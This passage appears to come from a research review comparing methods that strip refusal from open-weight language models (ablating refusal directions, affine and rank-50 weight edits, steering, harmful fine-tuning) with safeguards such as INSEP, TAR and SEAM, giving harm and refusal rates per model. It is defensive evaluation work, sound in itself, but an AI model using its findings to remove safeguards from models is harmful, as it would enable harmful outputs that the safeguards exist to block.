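### Results by attack

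The next table shows average harm under each attack, where lower is safer.

| Safeguard | Ablation | Affine editing | Several directions | Automated search | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AMRA | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
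| ART | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Booster | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| ReFAT | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Latent adversarial training almost completely stopped affine editing but barely reduced the harm from ablation. The two edits act along the same direction and differ mainly in where they move the activations, so a defence can resist one but not the other. AMRA's harm scores look good throughout, but its composite score is low because it often damaged the model. On Gemma-2-2B, only 17% of its responses were direct.

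Removing several directions was the strongest attack on INSEP for four of the eight models. This makes sense because INSEP reduces the separation between harmful and harmless prompts only along the difference in means, and the multi-direction attack uses other directions. The harm was still low on average.

On undefended models, removing several directions did no better overall than removing one, but results varied widely between models. On Phi-4, harm was 0.10 with one direction removed and 0.43 with several removed. On Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.80 and 0.20, respectively. Phi-4 may rely on more directions, or the estimate of its single direction may have been poor, since the automated search reached 0.84 on that model.

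### How far to trust the ranking

INSEP's developers chose the attacks, the score and the settings. They also wrote their own versions of ReFAT, ART and AMRA because no public code was available. ReFAT's results are the most doubtful. In their tests, harm after ablation was higher with ReFAT than with no defence, whereas Muhamed and colleagues, using a published ReFAT model, found an attack success rate of 4.4%. When Muhamed and colleagues trained ReFAT themselves on five other models, the rate ranged from 0% to 58%. ReFAT's low rank may therefore reflect how hard the method is to reproduce, so the rank is weak evidence against training a model to refuse without its usual refusal direction.

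Tuning also changes the scores. Brugere and colleagues trained 100 versions of each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B and selected the best by a score that included only affine editing and supplied openings. Tuning raised circuit breaking's composite from 0.46 to 0.76, still below INSEP's 0.86 with default settings. But the tuned version had a harm score of 0.82 under ablation, which was not part of the selection score, and its composite against the strongest attack would be only about 0.16. One of the INSEP versions selected this way had a similar weakness, with a harm score of 0.31 under ablation.

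INSEP had an advantage against supplied openings because it was trained on them, and most of the other safeguards were not. Adding a similar training term to ReFAT cut its harm under that attack from 0.53 to 0.20. But leaving the attack out of the benchmark hardly changes the result, with INSEP still first at 0.79 and ART second at 0.54.

The attacker's prompts came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker used a different collection, and harm was still only 0.03, compared with 0.49 for the undefended model. A more serious gap in the testing is that no attacker optimised or repeatedly re-estimated a direction on the defended model. Re-estimation greatly weakened all four defences that Muhamed and colleagues tested this way.

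The benchmark also leaves out DeepRefusal, extended refusals and fail-closed training, so it does not compare INSEP with the methods that have the best evidence of redundant refusal. It omits decoys too, because Muhamed and colleagues released DDO after the tests had finished.

None of the seven defences helped against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, harm was 0.73 for the undefended model, 0.72 for INSEP and between 0.71 and 0.79 for the other defences.

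### Defences against fine-tuning under ablation

Other safeguards aim to resist fine-tuning itself. Kuo and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether two of them, TAR and SEAM, also resist ablation.

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during training and penalises the model if it then prefers harmful answers to refusals. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. A fine-tuning step of size η moves the weights by −ηg_h, and to first order this changes the loss on ordinary text by

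−η (g_h · g_b)

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. The product g_h · g_b is then negative, so the change is positive, and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. Ablation takes no gradient steps, so it does not trigger this damage.

Kuo and colleagues applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives attack success rates before and after ablation on two sets of harmful requests, along with each model's MMLU score before the attack.

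| Safeguard | BeaverTails, before and after | AdvBench, before and after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13%, 85% | 5%, 97% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2%, 73% | 0%, 96% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5%, 26% | 4%, 62% | 47.4% |

For the rates after ablation, Kuo and colleagues made 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as a success if any variant gave a harmful answer. A single variant, chosen using other requests, succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests with SEAM but only 6% with TAR. On this test, the edit would therefore have been little use against TAR to someone who wanted a single edited model to share.

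TAR was more resistant, but its MMLU score was about 20 points below the undefended model's. It refused 2.4% of ordinary harmless instructions and SEAM refused 2.6%, while the undefended model refused 0.1%. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR works better because it keeps harmful and harmless requests further apart in the activations, even after ablation. Damage to the model could also explain the result, since they did not measure whether the responses to harmful requests were coherent or direct. After ablation, TAR's answers to ordinary instructions became less like the reference answers, while the other two models' answers became more like them.

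The result may not generalise. Among models with 1 to 2 billion parameters trained with TAR, ablation succeeded on 16% of requests for Llama, 26% for Qwen and 76% for Gemma. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model are also inconsistent. On HarmBench, a third set of requests, the paper's main results give a success rate of 33% with TAR, but a later table gives 77% for the same 96 variants. In a separate experiment with different training and a different judge, ablation succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests with TAR.

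That experiment also combined TAR with ART. With both defenses, ablation succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%, compared with 99% and 77% for the undefended model. With TAR alone, the rates were 83% and 50%. Training against both attacks therefore gave partial protection against each.

### Older and newer releases

If recent safety training spreads refusal over more directions, ablation should leave more refusal in newer models. The developer of an optimisation-based method for removing refusal reported that removing directions often fails on the latest models. In November 2026, Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer releases, using the same prompts, number of search trials and limit on how much an edit could change the model's predictions for harmless prompts.

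Young used several methods that remove one or more estimated directions. Another method fits a rank-50 edit to each matrix, without estimating a direction, so that the outputs for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones. WildGuard, an automatic judge, then classified whether each edited model still refused each of 972 other harmful prompts. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

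| Pair | Before editing | After removing directions | After the rank-50 edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small, 2024 and 2025 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After directions were removed, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than the older one, with no uniform trend. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. Its two models refused about equally often before editing, but the newer one refused far more often after directions were removed. The rank-50 edit, however, removed refusal from both. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused more often before editing but not after.

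Most of these differences are uncertain because Young ran each search only once on the larger models. On the two small Qwen models, a second run with a different random seed changed the refusal rate in all ten tests, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2. It also reduced the 14.2-point difference after the rank-50 edit to zero. Young allowed for this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase after directions were removed stood out under both.

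The results also depended on the prompts. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 prompts, all requests for malicious code. In the Gemma pair, the newer model kept 49 points more refusal on these but 7 points less on the public sets, so the small overall increase is weak evidence about refusal in general. No human checked the labels from WildGuard, the judge. WildGuard also comes from the developer of the OLMo models, but scoring with a second judge gave a similar OLMo increase of 32 points.

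The paired models differ in more than their safety training. Both Gemma models and both OLMo models rescale the output of each attention and MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, which can partly undo an edit to the weights. Suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and an edited matrix produces (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. If the model then doubles the first entry, the result, (1.6, −0.6), has a component of 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 along r̂. When Young corrected one method for the rescaling, the OLMo difference under that method fell only from 61 to 57 points, so rescaling explains little of it.

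How much refusal remained also depended on the limits Young set. Other people's published edits left much less refusal in two of the newer models, with little loss of ability. The figures therefore do not show how much refusal would remain after a determined attack.

### What the releases reveal about how models represent refusal

Removing the difference in means from Gemma-4-31B left its refusal rate at 90%, about where it started, while the rank-50 edit reduced it to 0.6%. An auditor who tried only the first method would have wrongly concluded that refusal in this model was very hard to remove.

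The two kinds of edit differ in objective and search method as well as rank, so the success of the rank-50 edit does not show that refusal occupied many dimensions either. A rank-50 edit might succeed because it includes one important direction that the difference in means does not capture.

The results for the two OLMo models partly support the idea that the representation of refusal changed. In the newer model, removing several directions left a refusal rate of 42%, compared with 65–68% for methods that remove one, as one would expect if refusal used more directions. In the older model, the best single-direction method left 4% and removing several left 27%, so removing more directions did not reliably make the attack stronger, even within one model family.

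Young mentions that the more varied refusal openings studied in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* could be the cause. Young did not measure the number of directions, and the training of the two OLMo releases may differ in other relevant ways. Later layers could also have compensated for the edit.

### Steering against hardened models

Few tests have measured whether these safeguards resist steering. Brugere and colleagues reviewed eight earlier defences, of which only circuit breaking had been tested against steering by its developers. Their own benchmark has no attack that only adds a vector to the activations. Its closest attack is affine editing, which can combine a projection with a shift along the refusal direction.

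A model that resists ablation may still be vulnerable to steering. In the earlier two-signal model, with separate checks for violence and fraud, no single projection stopped both kinds of refusal, but subtracting one vector did. Training a model to refuse after each of its directions is set to zero does not prepare it for steering that pushes activations far past zero.

Existing tests, such as those by Wang and colleagues, mostly use ordinary chat models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) comes closer to comparing safeguards directly. It covers three ways of teaching refusal, applied to three base models that had no safety training. The first method trained the model to imitate good responses, the second added written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and the third, ORPO, trained it to prefer good responses to bad ones. When the researchers then steered the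 models towards and away from refusal, the reliability of steering depended on the model's architecture as well as its training.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much individual attention heads and MLPs contributed to refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, imitation and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over all the components they examined, while training with reasoning concentrated it in a few:

| Training of Gemma-2-9B | Effect on refusal | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused |
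|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Spread evenly | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Imitation with reasoning | Concentrated | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | Spread evenly | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Spreading refusal over more components did not by itself stop jailbreaks. The imitation and ORPO models had similar internal patterns, but jailbreaks succeeded against them at very different rates. Part of that difference may come from the training data, since ORPO used a different set of prompts. Both models refused about a third of the harmless lookalike prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the even spread contributed to this. Many components can still write along the same direction, so an even spread is not evidence that a model would keep refusing after that direction is ablated.

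Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods combined all the properties a developer would want: refusal that does not depend on a few components, safety gains that do not reduce general ability, and behaviour that the developer can correct with small edits. In their experiments, improving one of these made another worse. A developer who makes refusal harder for attackers to edit may therefore find it harder to correct.
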